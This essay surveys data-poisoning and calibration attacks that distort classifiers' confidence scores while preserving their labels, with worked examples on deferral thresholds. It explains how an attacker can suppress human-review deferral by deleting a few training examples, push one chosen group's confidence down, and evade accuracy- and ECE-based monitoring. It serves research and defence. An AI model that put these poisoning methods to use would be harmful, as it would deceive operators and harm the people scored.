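# Training-time poisoning that distorts a model's confidence but not its predicted labels

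## Confidence scores and attacks that leave the label alone

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as chest X-rays into "healthy" or "pneumonia" and card payments into "genuine" or "fraudulent". Most modern classifiers also output a confidence score, which estimates how likely the chosen class is to be right, and many systems act on that score. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network has low confidence about whether the road is clear, and a hospital should pass a case to a doctor when the diagnostic network's confidence is low.

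An attacker can damage a system that relies on confidence scores without making it misclassify anything. Most research on sabotaged training concerns attacks that cause wrong answers, usually through data poisoning, which means adding, removing or altering training examples. A smaller literature covers attacks that change the confidence score but not the answers. For example, a self-driving car whose score is too high never falls back on its other sensors, and a diagnostic system whose score is too low refers every case to a doctor.

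### From raw scores to confidence

For an input, a neural classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ real numbers $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability (the argmax), and the confidence is that probability. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the model predicts the first class with confidence 0.67.

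Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the confidence to 0.87, and halving the original logits lowers it to 0.51. The predicted label is the first class in every case, because multiplying the logits by the same positive factor doesn't change which is largest, and softmax keeps their order. Guo and colleagues write this scaling as division by a temperature $T$. The confidence falls towards $1/K$ as $T$ grows and rises towards 1 as $T$ approaches zero. They fit $T$ on held-out labelled data, which improves the confidences and leaves accuracy unchanged.

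That guarantee is just as useful to an attacker, because on any test set the rescaling does not change statistics that depend only on predicted and true labels, such as accuracy, per-class error rates and the confusion matrix.

Real attacks during training can also change some predicted labels. In *Temperature Scaling Attack Disrupting Model Confidence in Federated Learning*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026) apply the wrong temperature while some participants train a shared model, which changes its weights and therefore a few labels. They report accuracy changes of less than 2%.

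### Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

Whether a confidence of 0.8 is too high or too low depends on how often such predictions turn out right. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as $P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$ for every $p$, where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Confidence is continuous, so no finite sample can settle the matter for every $p$, and the usual workaround is to sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compare averages. Expected calibration error (ECE) is

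$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

where $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct predictions in bin $B_m$ and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their mean confidence. Signed ECE, in the form that Lee and colleagues use, drops the absolute value:

$$\text{sECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left( \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right)$$

Negative values mean overconfidence and positive values underconfidence.

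Suppose a two-class model makes 1,000 predictions, which are grouped into confidence bins with a boundary at 0.8. It makes 400 predictions at confidence 0.60, of which 280 are right, and 600 at confidence 0.95, of which 540 are right. Someone then triples all the model's logits.

| | Share | Accuracy | Clean confidence | Clean gap | Confidence after tripling | Gap after tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
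| Lower bin | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.77 | −0.07 |
| Upper bin | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| ECE | | | | 0.070 | | 0.088 |
| Signed ECE | | | | +0.010 | | −0.088 |

Accuracy is 82% in both cases. ECE rises only from 0.070 to 0.088, but the signed value shows that a model that was overconfident in some places and underconfident in others has become overconfident everywhere. The direction of the error matters because overconfidence keeps the safeguard from triggering when it should, while underconfidence triggers it needlessly.

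Signed ECE equals accuracy minus mean confidence, regardless of how the bins are chosen. This is because averaging the bins' accuracies, weighted by bin size, gives the overall accuracy, and averaging their confidences the same way gives the mean confidence. For the clean model above, signed ECE is 0.82 − 0.81 = 0.01.

Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in the signed error. As *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out, a signed value smaller in size than the ECE means that the model is overconfident in some places and underconfident in others. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023), a large evaluation of uncertainty estimation methods, found that this rarely matters in practice, since most models err in one direction on nearly all predictions. That finding is less reassuring for attacked models, since an attacker may push confidence in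 both directions on purpose. For two-class models, *V-ECE* (2026) avoids cancellation by totalling overconfidence and underconfidence separately. In the clean example, the overconfident part is 0.03 and the underconfident part is 0.04, which add up to the ECE of 0.07. Readers comparing papers should also check the sign convention, because in *ProSelfLC* (2022) a positive signed error means overconfidence.

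Miscalibration alone is poor evidence of tampering. Guo and colleagues found an ECE of 4 to 10% on most of the datasets and networks they tried, and 16.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes. Their explanation is that a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident, so its confidence keeps rising after it has stopped tracking accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that later image models were much better calibrated, particularly those that do not use convolutions. A defender therefore needs to know what ECE to expect from a clean model of the same kind.

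### Equal accuracy and equal labels

"The labels stay the same" can mean that the clean and attacked models have the same accuracy, or that they predict the same label for each input. The second condition, called label agreement, is stricter.

Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree on many inputs. They can disagree on an input only if at least one of them is wrong about it, so the disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) states this bound as a lemma. Two models that are both 90% accurate can thus disagree on up to 20% of inputs, and they reach that figure when they never make mistakes on the same input. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 81% of inputs, which *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives as the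 agreement to expect by chance. They could also make identical mistakes and agree on every input, so accuracy alone doesn't show how often two models agree.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also measured how much a network's predictions vary between training runs when there is no attacker. They trained the same network five times on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, using the same data and training procedure but different random choices. Accuracy was about 91.7% in each run, and pairs of runs disagreed on about 8% of test images. Fixing the starting weights and data order eliminated disagreement on CPUs. On GPUs, where parallel arithmetic is not fully repeatable, runs still disagreed on 3.7% of test images.

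Unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence than label agreement that an attack preserves a model's labels, but 92% agreement would not by itself be evidence that the attack is detectable. A fair baseline for a poisoned model is a second clean model trained with a different random seed. If poisoning changes no more labels than retraining does, someone who compares the new model's predictions with the old model's would have little reason to suspect an attack.

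### Attacks on inputs after training

The first attacks on confidence altered the inputs to a finished model rather than its training data. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) compute a tiny change to an image's pixels that would raise the model's confidence in its current label. They apply that change if the label is wrong and the reverse if it is right. If this flips the label, they halve the step and try again, up to 15 times, and if every attempt fails they return the original image, so the label never changes. On ImageNet, a benchmark of 1,000 image classes, the accuracy of a ResNet50 network stayed at 76.01% at every attack strength, but the attack disrupted the order of the confidence scores. When the attacker had full knowledge of another network, EfficientNet, almost none of that network's 20% most confident predictions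 were right.

The method needs the true label of each image, or a good guess at it, which Galil and El-Yaniv concede is a weakness. Later work suggests that a rough guess is enough. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses a model's clean confidence as the guess, pushing high scores down and low ones up. For the two confidence measures tested this way, the probability that a correct answer outscored an incorrect one fell to between 0.262 and 0.461, where random scores would give 0.5.

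Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, systematically studied four attacks that change a model's confidence while keeping its label fixed. An underconfidence attack shrinks the gap between the top class and the runner-up, and an overconfidence attack pushes the top probability towards 1. A maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence on correct predictions and raises it on wrong ones. A random confidence attack picks a random target confidence for each input, which produces plausible-looking scores that carry little information. Their results for a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100 were as follows.

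| Attack | ECE | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.916 |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.465 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.996 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.502 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.514 |

The overconfidence row looks mild because confidence cannot exceed 1, so a model that is right 88% of the time can be overconfident by at most about 12 points on average. Underconfidence can reach accuracy minus $1/K$, here about 87 points. An overconfidence attack can therefore succeed completely and still leave ECE low. At a mean confidence of 0.996, the attacked model is almost certain of nearly every mistake it makes.

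*The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as bank accounts linked by payments. The attacker knows the model and adds or removes links next to one target node. A link is either present or absent, so a single edit can flip the label. The method therefore ranks candidate edits by how likely they are to flip the label, and tries to restore the original label if it changes. On PubMed, one of the test graphs, the ECE of a model with temperature scaling reached 0.135, compared with 0.074 for a direct transfer of the image attack.

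Dang and colleagues also derive a formula in which more accurate models are more vulnerable to both underconfidence and overconfidence attacks. This matches the ceiling above for underconfidence, but for overconfidence it is hard to reconcile with ECE as defined here. A model whose confidence is always 1 has an ECE of one minus its accuracy, which shrinks as accuracy improves. In line with this calculation, Obadinma and colleagues expect overconfidence attacks to do more harm to less accurate models.

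### What changes when the attack happens in training

All these attackers must get at each input they want to affect. Lee and colleagues list the costs: access to the model's internals or many queries to it, and perturbations fine enough that sensor noise or image compression can spoil them. An attack during training puts the distortion into the model itself, and nothing need be done to any later input. A detector that screens inputs for tampering then has nothing to find, except where the attack waits for a planted pattern. (Such detectors already do badly here. One that scored 90.1 on a 100-point scale against an ordinary attack on CIFAR-100, where 50 is chance, scored 54.2 against the underconfidence version in the tests by Obadinma and colleagues.)

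Altering training gives the attacker less control over labels. Galil and El-Yaniv can check the label after every step and back off if it changes, but an attacker who alters training can't check labels on future inputs. It is therefore more natural to claim that such an attack preserves accuracy, and agreement between the clean and poisoned models' labels has to be measured separately. Moving confidence in opposite directions for right and wrong predictions is probably harder too, because the attacker doesn't know which future predictions will be wrong.

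Lee and colleagues argue that such attacks escape notice because deployed systems usually monitor accuracy or loss, while checking calibration takes representative labelled data that operators rarely have. The second reason is only partly convincing, because accuracy needs labelled data too. Anyone who can compute accuracy can also compute signed ECE, which additionally requires only the mean of the confidences the model already outputs. Unsigned ECE does take more data, since every bin needs enough examples. For attacks that shift confidence in one direction, the obstacle to checking calibration therefore seems to be habit more than a lack of data.

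### Access and scope

An attacker's options depend first on what they control. An attacker with access only to the training data edits examples or labels, and the victim trains as usual. Obadinma and colleagues describe a 2023 attack of this type by Zeng and colleagues, in which poisoned data creates a region of high confidence around chosen inputs that are unlike anything the model should recognise. Few studies of confidence limit the attacker to the training data.

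An attacker can also corrupt the calibration set, which is smaller than the training set. Temperature scaling fits one number on this held-out set and leaves the network's weights fixed, so corrupting the set can distort every confidence without changing any predicted label. Suppose a two-class model is right 95% of the time at confidence 0.95, and an attacker flips a random tenth of the labels in the calibration set. Those predictions now appear right only 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1), and the fitted temperature will lower confidence to match. Other recalibration methods don't guarantee that predicted labels stay the same. Guo and colleagues note that methods based on binning tend to change some predictions.

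An attacker who controls the training procedure can change the loss, the settings or the updates, which requires more access than adding bad examples to a dataset. Lee and colleagues study federated learning, in which many devices train one model together without pooling their data. Their attacker controls training on the compromised devices, which make up fewer than half of the total, but cannot tamper with the server or the honest devices. A model's owner has even more power, controlling the data, the training and any later adjustment of scores. An owner who carries out the attack does not need to evade the developer, but must deceive auditors and the people the model scores.

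Attacks also differ in which inputs they affect, which determines whether an average can reveal them. A shift across all inputs shows up in the signed ECE of any ordinary test set. A shift confined to a chosen region barely changes the average. If the region holds 1% of inputs and the attack lowers confidence there by 0.40, mean confidence over the whole set falls by 0.004, well within the variation between unpoisoned models. A backdoor changes behaviour only when the input carries a planted pattern, called the trigger. A test set without the trigger can give a normal ECE, and a defender who does not know the pattern cannot add it to the test inputs.

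## What a shifted score does to abstention and deferral: a worked example

The harm from a distorted confidence score depends on how a system uses the score. Systems commonly act on predictions that score above a threshold and defer the rest. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) suggest sending deferred inputs to a human specialist or to whatever system did the job before.

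### Coverage and selective risk

Research on classifiers that can decline to answer goes back to C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe a selective classifier as a pair $(f, g)$. Here $f$ is an ordinary classifier, and $g(x)$ is 1 if the system answers input $x$ and 0 if it abstains. (Their definition also allows $g$ to be a probability of answering.) Coverage $\Phi$ is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk $R$ is the error rate among those:

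$$\Phi = E[g(X)], \qquad R = \frac{E[\ell(f(X), Y)\, g(X)]}{\Phi}$$

where the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applies the idea by setting $g(x) = 1$ when the confidence is at least a threshold $\theta$. Lowering $\theta$ raises coverage, and plotting selective risk against coverage as $\theta$ varies gives the risk–coverage curve. The paper's CIFAR-10 network, which was 93.5% accurate at full coverage, had a selective risk of 0.9% at 79% coverage and 4.9% at 96%. Each threshold gives one pair of coverage and risk, which Sun et al. (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, call an operating point.

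### A calibrated model with a threshold of 0.8

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 inputs and uses only two levels of confidence. It gives 800 inputs a confidence of 0.95 and labels 760 of them correctly. It gives the other 200 a confidence of 0.70 and labels 140 correctly. Confidence matches accuracy at both levels, so ECE is zero. The model makes 100 errors in total.

With a threshold of 0.8, the system answers the 800 and defers the 200. Coverage is 0.8 and selective risk is 5% (40 errors in 800 answers). The reviewers receive the other 60 of the 100 errors, and we assume for simplicity that they correct all 60.

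A threshold of 0.8 could come from weighing errors against deferrals. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a deferral has a loss of 0.2. Answering at confidence $p$ has an average loss of $1 - p$, which is lower than the loss from deferring whenever $p$ is above 0.8. This is a version of Chow's rule. Cattelan and Silva note that if the model's probabilities are the true ones, its highest class probability is the best possible score to threshold. In the example, the system's total loss is 80, with 40 from errors and 40 from deferrals. Answering everything would give a loss of 100, and deferring everything would give a loss of 200.

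### Three distortions of the same scores

Now suppose an attack changes the scores but none of the 1,000 predicted labels, and the operator keeps the threshold at 0.8. Accuracy is 90% in every row.

| | Inputs deferred | Errors that pass | Coverage | Selective risk | ECE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 200 | 40 | 0.8 | 5% | 0 | 80 |
| Overconfidence: the 200 rise to 0.90 | 0 | 100 | 1.0 | 10% | 0.04 | 100 |
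| Underconfidence: the 800 fall to 0.75 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.16 | 200 |
| Chosen group: 100 of the 800 fall to 0.60 | 300 | 35 | 0.7 | 5% | 0.035 | 95 |

Under the overconfidence attack, the system defers nothing, so all 100 errors pass and the outcome is the same as with a classifier that cannot abstain. Yet the attack raises the score by 0.20 on only a fifth of the inputs, so ECE is 0.04, no higher than Guo and colleagues found for most ordinary networks. Overconfidence can also mislead people who see the score directly. Obadinma and colleagues cite user studies in which people relied more on a system when its confidence was high, and in which just a few confidently wrong answers damaged their trust.

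The underconfidence attack lets no errors through, but reviewers get 1,000 cases instead of 200 and the model is no longer useful. The total cost rises to 200 units, so under these assumptions lost automation costs more than missed errors. If a deferral cost 0.02 units, the underconfidence attack would cost 20 units and the overconfidence attack still 100, although 0.8 would then no longer be the right threshold. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis on selective prediction, describes the attacker's corresponding aims as hiding errors and denying service.

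An operator can undo either attack's effect on abstention by moving the threshold. After the overconfidence attack, the doubtful inputs score 0.90 and the safe ones 0.95, so a threshold of 0.92 separates them again. After the underconfidence attack, a threshold of 0.72 does the same. Both changes restore a coverage of 0.8 and a selective risk of 5%, although the scores are still wrong.

### Lowering confidence for a chosen group

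In the last row of the table, the attacker picks 100 of the 800 safe inputs and lowers the model's confidence on them to 0.60. The model labels 95 of these 100 correctly. A lender might do this to applicants it would rather not serve. The system now defers all 100, along with the 200 doubtful inputs.

Selective risk is still 5%, because the 700 inputs the system answers contain 35 errors. An operator who tracks only accuracy and selective risk would see no change. Coverage falls by ten percentage points, but it would fall by only one point if the affected group had ten inputs.

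Moving the threshold does not help here because the group now scores below the 200 doubtful inputs. If the threshold is low enough for the system to answer the group, the system also answers everything else. The risk–coverage curve itself has become worse, as the selective risks below show (the system breaks ties at random).

| Coverage | Clean model, or either ranking-preserving attack | Chosen-group attack |
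|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| 90% | 7.8% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measure such damage against a perfect ranking, which puts every correct prediction ahead of every wrong one. With 900 correct predictions, a perfect ranking has zero risk at 80% coverage. The clean model falls 5 points short of that, and the attacked model falls 8.1 points short.

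Oddly, the attacked curve also has higher risk at 90% coverage than at 100%. That would be weak evidence of tampering, because risk can also rise as coverage shrinks in an unattacked model. Cattelan and Silva show this at the low end of coverage for EfficientNet-V2-XL on ImageNet, whose risk never falls below 5%.

Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, would not restore the group's original confidence. It replaces each score with an estimate of accuracy and never gives a higher score a lower estimate. Here accuracy is 95% at 0.60 and 70% at 0.70, so it would pool the two levels and give all 300 inputs a confidence of 0.78, and the system would still defer the group. A method without that constraint, such as giving each bin its observed accuracy, would restore the group to 0.95, but only because no other inputs in this example score 0.60. In a real model, the same bin would also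 contain inputs on which the model is less accurate, and no function of the score alone could separate them from the group.

### Why the ranking decides

Write $s(x)$ for the clean confidence and suppose an attack replaces it with $h(s(x))$, where $h$ is strictly increasing, so that a higher score always stays higher. Then for every threshold $\theta$,

$$\{x : h(s(x)) \ge h(\theta)\} = \{x : s(x) \ge \theta\}$$

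The attacked system with threshold $h(\theta)$ answers the same inputs as the clean system with threshold $\theta$. The predicted labels are also unchanged, so the risk–coverage curve stays the same. If the operator keeps the old threshold $\theta$, the system moves to a different point on that curve.

Rabanser and Papernot use this argument to explain why monotone recalibration does not improve selective prediction, and *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) states the same invariance for selective accuracy. By the same argument, an attack that applies a monotone distortion to confidence can't damage the curve. The argument doesn't cover the chosen-group attack, because that attack gives two different scores to inputs that all had a confidence of 0.95, and no function of the old score could do that.

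The increase has to be strict. If the overconfidence attack raised the 200 doubtful inputs to 0.95, they would tie with the 800 and no threshold could separate them. Selective risk would then be about 10% at any coverage. Rounding can create such ties when an attack pushes confidence very close to 1. With two classes and 32-bit arithmetic, for example, logit gaps of 20 and 25 both give a confidence of exactly 1. Rabanser and Papernot likewise warn against histogram binning for selective prediction, because it gives every input in a bin the same score.

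A model's calibration doesn't determine how well its confidence ranks correct predictions above mistakes. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compare two imaginary models that predict stock movements. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.95, so it is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its mistakes from its correct predictions. Model B is right only 40% of the time, and reports 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.40, yet with a threshold of 0.5 it answers 40% of inputs and makes no errors.

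For this reason, ECE does not show which kind of attack took place. In the worked example it is 0.04 after the overconfidence attack and 0.035 after the chosen-group attack, though a new threshold repairs only the first. The AUROC differs between the two because it measures ranking, as the chance that a correct prediction outscores a wrong one (ties count half). It is 0.72 for the clean model, stays there after the overconfidence and underconfidence attacks, and drops to 0.67 after the chosen-group attack, although an attack on a small enough group would barely change it.

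### When the operator sets the threshold

Poisoning happens during training, so the operator may choose the threshold after the attack. If the operator chooses it from the attacked model's scores on clean labelled data, a strictly increasing distortion has no effect on abstention.

Geifman and El-Yaniv give a procedure for choosing the threshold this way. The operator sets a maximum error rate. The procedure then sorts a labelled sample by confidence and runs a binary search for the threshold. At each candidate, it counts the errors among the inputs above the threshold and computes an upper bound on their true error rate. If the bound is below the target, it tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. With about 5,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and an allowed failure probability of 0.001, the error rate on separate test images stayed within the computed bound for all six targets, from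 1% to 6%. The search uses only the order of the scores, so it would select the same inputs before and after an attack that preserves the ranking.

An operator with no labels can fix the coverage instead, for instance by always deferring the 20% of inputs with the lowest scores. Galil and El-Yaniv observe that users often set thresholds to reach a desired coverage. Fixing the coverage also cancels any strictly increasing distortion, and it needs few inputs. At the rate Rabanser and Papernot give for the sampling error, 500 inputs would be enough to set a coverage of 80% to within roughly 2 percentage points. The disadvantage is that the system still defers only a fifth of its inputs even if they all become harder.

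Ranking-preserving attacks are therefore dangerous mainly when the threshold doesn't come from the current model's scores. It may come from an earlier version of the model, a written protocol, or a cost calculation like the one above, which assumes the scores are calibrated. A threshold can also go out of date when the model keeps training after deployment. Neither way of resetting the threshold helps against the chosen-group attack. Deferring the lowest 20% would still defer the whole group and half of the 200 doubtful inputs, with a selective risk of 8.1%.

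### Temperature can reorder inputs

Temperature scaling never changes the predicted label, but with more than two classes it can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Take two inputs to a three-class model:

| Logits | Confidence at temperature 1 | Confidence at temperature 5 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, −5) | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.79 | 0.43 |

At temperature 1, a model with a confidence threshold of 0.75 answers only the input with logits (2, 0, 0). At temperature 5, that input has the lower confidence of the two, so any threshold low enough for the model to answer it also has the model answer the other input.

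Rabanser and Papernot's formula for the confidence at temperature $T$ shows why:

$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne j_*} e^{-(z_{j_*} - z_j)/T}}$$

where $j_*$ is the predicted class. With two classes the sum has a single term, so the input with the larger gap between its logits has the higher confidence at every temperature. With more classes, each rival adds a term, and the terms grow at different rates as $T$ rises. The input with logits (2, 1, −5) has one close rival, while (2, 0, 0) has two more distant ones. At low temperatures the close rival matters most, and at high temperatures the number of rivals counts for more. The two confidences cross at a temperature of about 1.5.

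Confidence after temperature scaling depends on all the class probabilities, so inputs that start with equal confidence can end up with different confidences, as *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) points out. For example, probabilities of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both give a confidence of 0.6, but at temperature 2 the confidences become 0.55 and 0.46.

Researchers disagree about how much temperature scaling changes the ranking in practice. Rabanser and Papernot argue that swaps are rare because two inputs trade places only at isolated temperatures. That doesn't seem to show that swaps are rare, since a swapped pair stays swapped until its confidences cross again, and the pair in the table stays swapped at every temperature above 1.5. Their experiments provide better support. On three CIFAR-100 networks, temperature scaling improved ECE but left the gap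 to a perfect ranking largely unchanged. Galil and colleagues tested 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that temperature scaling improved the ranking for most of them, which requires many swaps. Cattelan and Silva interpret the same results as gains for some models and losses for others.

All these studies chose temperatures to improve the model. An attacker could choose one much further from 1, which would probably reorder more pairs. The formula still limits the damage, because the order approaches a ranking by the predicted class's lead over the runner-up as $T$ approaches zero, and by its lead over the average logit as $T$ grows. Both are plausible measures of confidence, and neither lets an attacker single out particular inputs. A system can also avoid the reordering by thresholding the gap between the two largest logits, because, as Cattelan and Silva note, temperature doesn't change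 how that score ranks inputs.

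## Changing only labels or examples

An attacker who can edit a dataset but not the training code can change a model's confidence only through the labels and examples it learns from. The simplest case to analyse is an ideal model that learns exactly how often each label occurs for each kind of input. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, pushes models toward this ideal. If 95% of X-rays of a certain kind carry the label "healthy", the loss on them is lowest when the model gives "healthy" a probability of 0.95.

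### Random flips lower confidence

Suppose there are two classes and the attacker flips each label with probability $r$. A label that had probability $p$ now has probability

$$p' = p(1-r) + (1-p)r = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2r)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

At a flip rate of $r = 0.10$, a probability of 0.95 falls to 0.86 and one of 0.70 falls to 0.66. Flipping multiplies each probability's distance from one half by $1-2r$, so the predicted label stays the same as long as $r$ is below one half. Confidence also can't exceed $1-r$, however clear the input.

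With $K$ classes, let the attacker replace a label, with probability $r$, by one of the other $K-1$ labels at random. Then

$$p_k' = p_k(1-r) + (1-p_k)\frac{r}{K-1}$$

and the classes keep their order as long as $r$ is below $(K-1)/K$. With ten classes, the ideal model would predict the same labels even if the attacker flipped 80% of them.

Both formulas are strictly increasing in the original probability, so uniform flips don't change the risk–coverage curve. At most, they move a system with a fixed threshold to a different point on it. In the earlier worked example, with 800 inputs at 0.95, 200 at 0.70 and a threshold of 0.8, flipping 10% of labels doesn't change what the system defers, because it lowers 0.95 only to 0.86, which is still above the threshold. If the flip rate passes one in six, the 800 safe inputs also drop below the threshold and the system defers everything.

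Flipping labels only within a chosen group does damage the ranking. To lower a group's confidence from 0.95 to 0.60, the attacker must flip 39% of the group's labels. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the attacker flips 0.4% of all labels.

### Deletion raises confidence

To make the ideal model overconfident, the attacker deletes examples whose label disagrees with the majority for that kind of input. If they delete a share $d$ of those examples, the majority label's probability rises from $p$ to

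$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-d)}$$

When 70% of labels agree, deleting 80% of the others raises the learned probability of the majority label from 0.70 to about 0.92 (0.70/0.76). The predicted label can't change, because deletion only widens the majority's lead. Relabelling those examples to match the majority instead would raise the probability to 0.94.

An attacker can disable a safeguard by deleting a few training examples. Suppose the 1,000 inputs of the worked example were the training set. Of the 200 doubtful examples, 60 have the minority label. If the attacker deletes 25 of these, or 2.5% of the training set, 140 of the remaining 175 doubtful examples have the majority label. This raises confidence to the threshold of 0.8, and the system stops deferring.

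Deletion takes more knowledge than random flipping because the attacker must know which labels are in the minority. A clean model trained on the same data can provide a good guess. Deletion also resembles ordinary data cleaning. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) uses a dataset in which a language model wrote short messages to fit an intended answer. The same model then answered each question without seeing that answer, and a row was kept only if the two answers matched. An attacker who controlled such a filter could raise confidence without adding any false labels.

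### Where real training departs from the ideal

A real network usually sees each input only once, so it has to estimate label frequencies from similar inputs. Suppose 100 similar examples determine a prediction, and the more likely label has a true share of 0.55. The other label will be in the majority by chance about 16% of the time. Flipping 10% of labels lowers the true share to 0.54 and raises that risk to about 21%. Flipping 40% lowers the share to 0.51 and raises the risk to about 42%. If the share starts at 0.95, flipping 40% of labels only lowers it to 0.59, and the risk is about 3%.

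The predicted labels that change should therefore mostly be those of inputs near the boundary between classes. Flipping a fraction $r$ of the training labels multiplies the number of examples needed to find the majority label by $1/(1-2r)^2$, which is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10% and 25 at 40%, so flips should be easier to hide in large datasets than in small ones.

Large networks can also memorise individual labels instead of learning label frequencies. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) analyses an extreme case, in which the training set contains every possible input exactly once, each with a single noisy label. The loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the label it saw, so its confidence is 1 everywhere and its ECE equals one minus its accuracy. Flipped labels make this model overconfident, the reverse of their effect in the ideal case. They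 also change its predictions, so with 10% of labels flipped, it gets about 10% of inputs wrong even if the classes never overlap.

So the same poisoned labels can raise or lower confidence, depending on how much the victim's network memorises, and an attacker limited to the data doesn't control how long the victim trains. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes memorisation as a general tendency of deep networks trained on noisy labels. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) includes a sample paper that reports overconfidence from label noise, but an AI system appears to have written that paper, so I would give it little weight.

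### A tenth of the labels flipped in practice

Khan and Misri's experiment is the closest to a test of the ideal case on a modern network. They fine-tuned Laya, a text model with about 395 million parameters. Given a message and a question with named options, such as which department should handle a ticket, Laya gives each option a probability. They trained it on 2,818 examples and tested it on 1,065 others with unaltered labels. In some runs, they first replaced a share of the training labels with other options chosen at random. In another, whenever they replaced a label, they used the wrong option that clean models most often confused with it.

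| Training labels replaced | Accuracy | ECE | Signed ECE | Predictions that differ from a clean model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 0.070 | −0.066 | 9.5% |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% | 0.064 | +0.046 | 8.1% |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% | 0.131 | +0.123 | 10.9% |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% | 0.244 | +0.243 | 17.7% |
| 20%, with the confusable option | 79.4% | 0.089 | +0.072 | 13.9% |

Flipping 10% of the training labels at random turned the model from overconfident to underconfident but barely changed its accuracy. The model disagreed with a clean model on 8.1% of test items, while two clean models with different random seeds disagreed on 9.5%. The flips therefore preserved the predicted labels by the baseline suggested earlier, a second clean training run. ECE improved slightly because it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so an operator watching only accuracy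 and ECE would have no reason to worry.

The shift is fairly close to what a model perfectly calibrated to the flipped labels would show, which is a signed ECE of roughly 0.08, 0.15 and 0.28 at the three random flip rates. The measured values are each about 0.03 lower, perhaps because this model tends to be somewhat overconfident about the labels it learns from. It probably had little time to memorise the wrong labels in only four passes over the data.

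When 20% or more of the labels are flipped, the attack no longer preserves accuracy. The loss is larger with less data, as the sampling argument suggests. Flipping 20% of labels lowered accuracy by 3.4 points with all 2,818 rows and by 5.6 points with half of them. The loss also depends on the type of model. With 10% flips, a simple word-frequency classifier trained on the same rows lost 3.1 points, while Laya lost 0.2.

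Replacing labels with a confusable option reduced accuracy much more than random flips at the same rate, and shifted confidence less. This may be because moving labels to a confusable class can make that class the most likely one. Suppose an input has label A with probability 0.55 and label B with 0.45, and the attacker changes 20% of A labels to B and 20% of B labels to C. A falls to 0.44 and B rises to 0.47, so an ideal model predicts B instead of A. An attacker who wants to distort only confidence should therefore spread the wrong labels over many classes.

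Khan and Misri made only one run at each noise setting, and for the 10% run their 95% interval for the change in accuracy goes from −1.7 to +1.4 points. A language model wrote all the data and labels, so the results may not carry over to human labels. It is also unclear how much of the underconfidence comes from the training itself, because their software fits temperatures on a slice of the training file, and in the noisy runs that slice also contained flipped labels.

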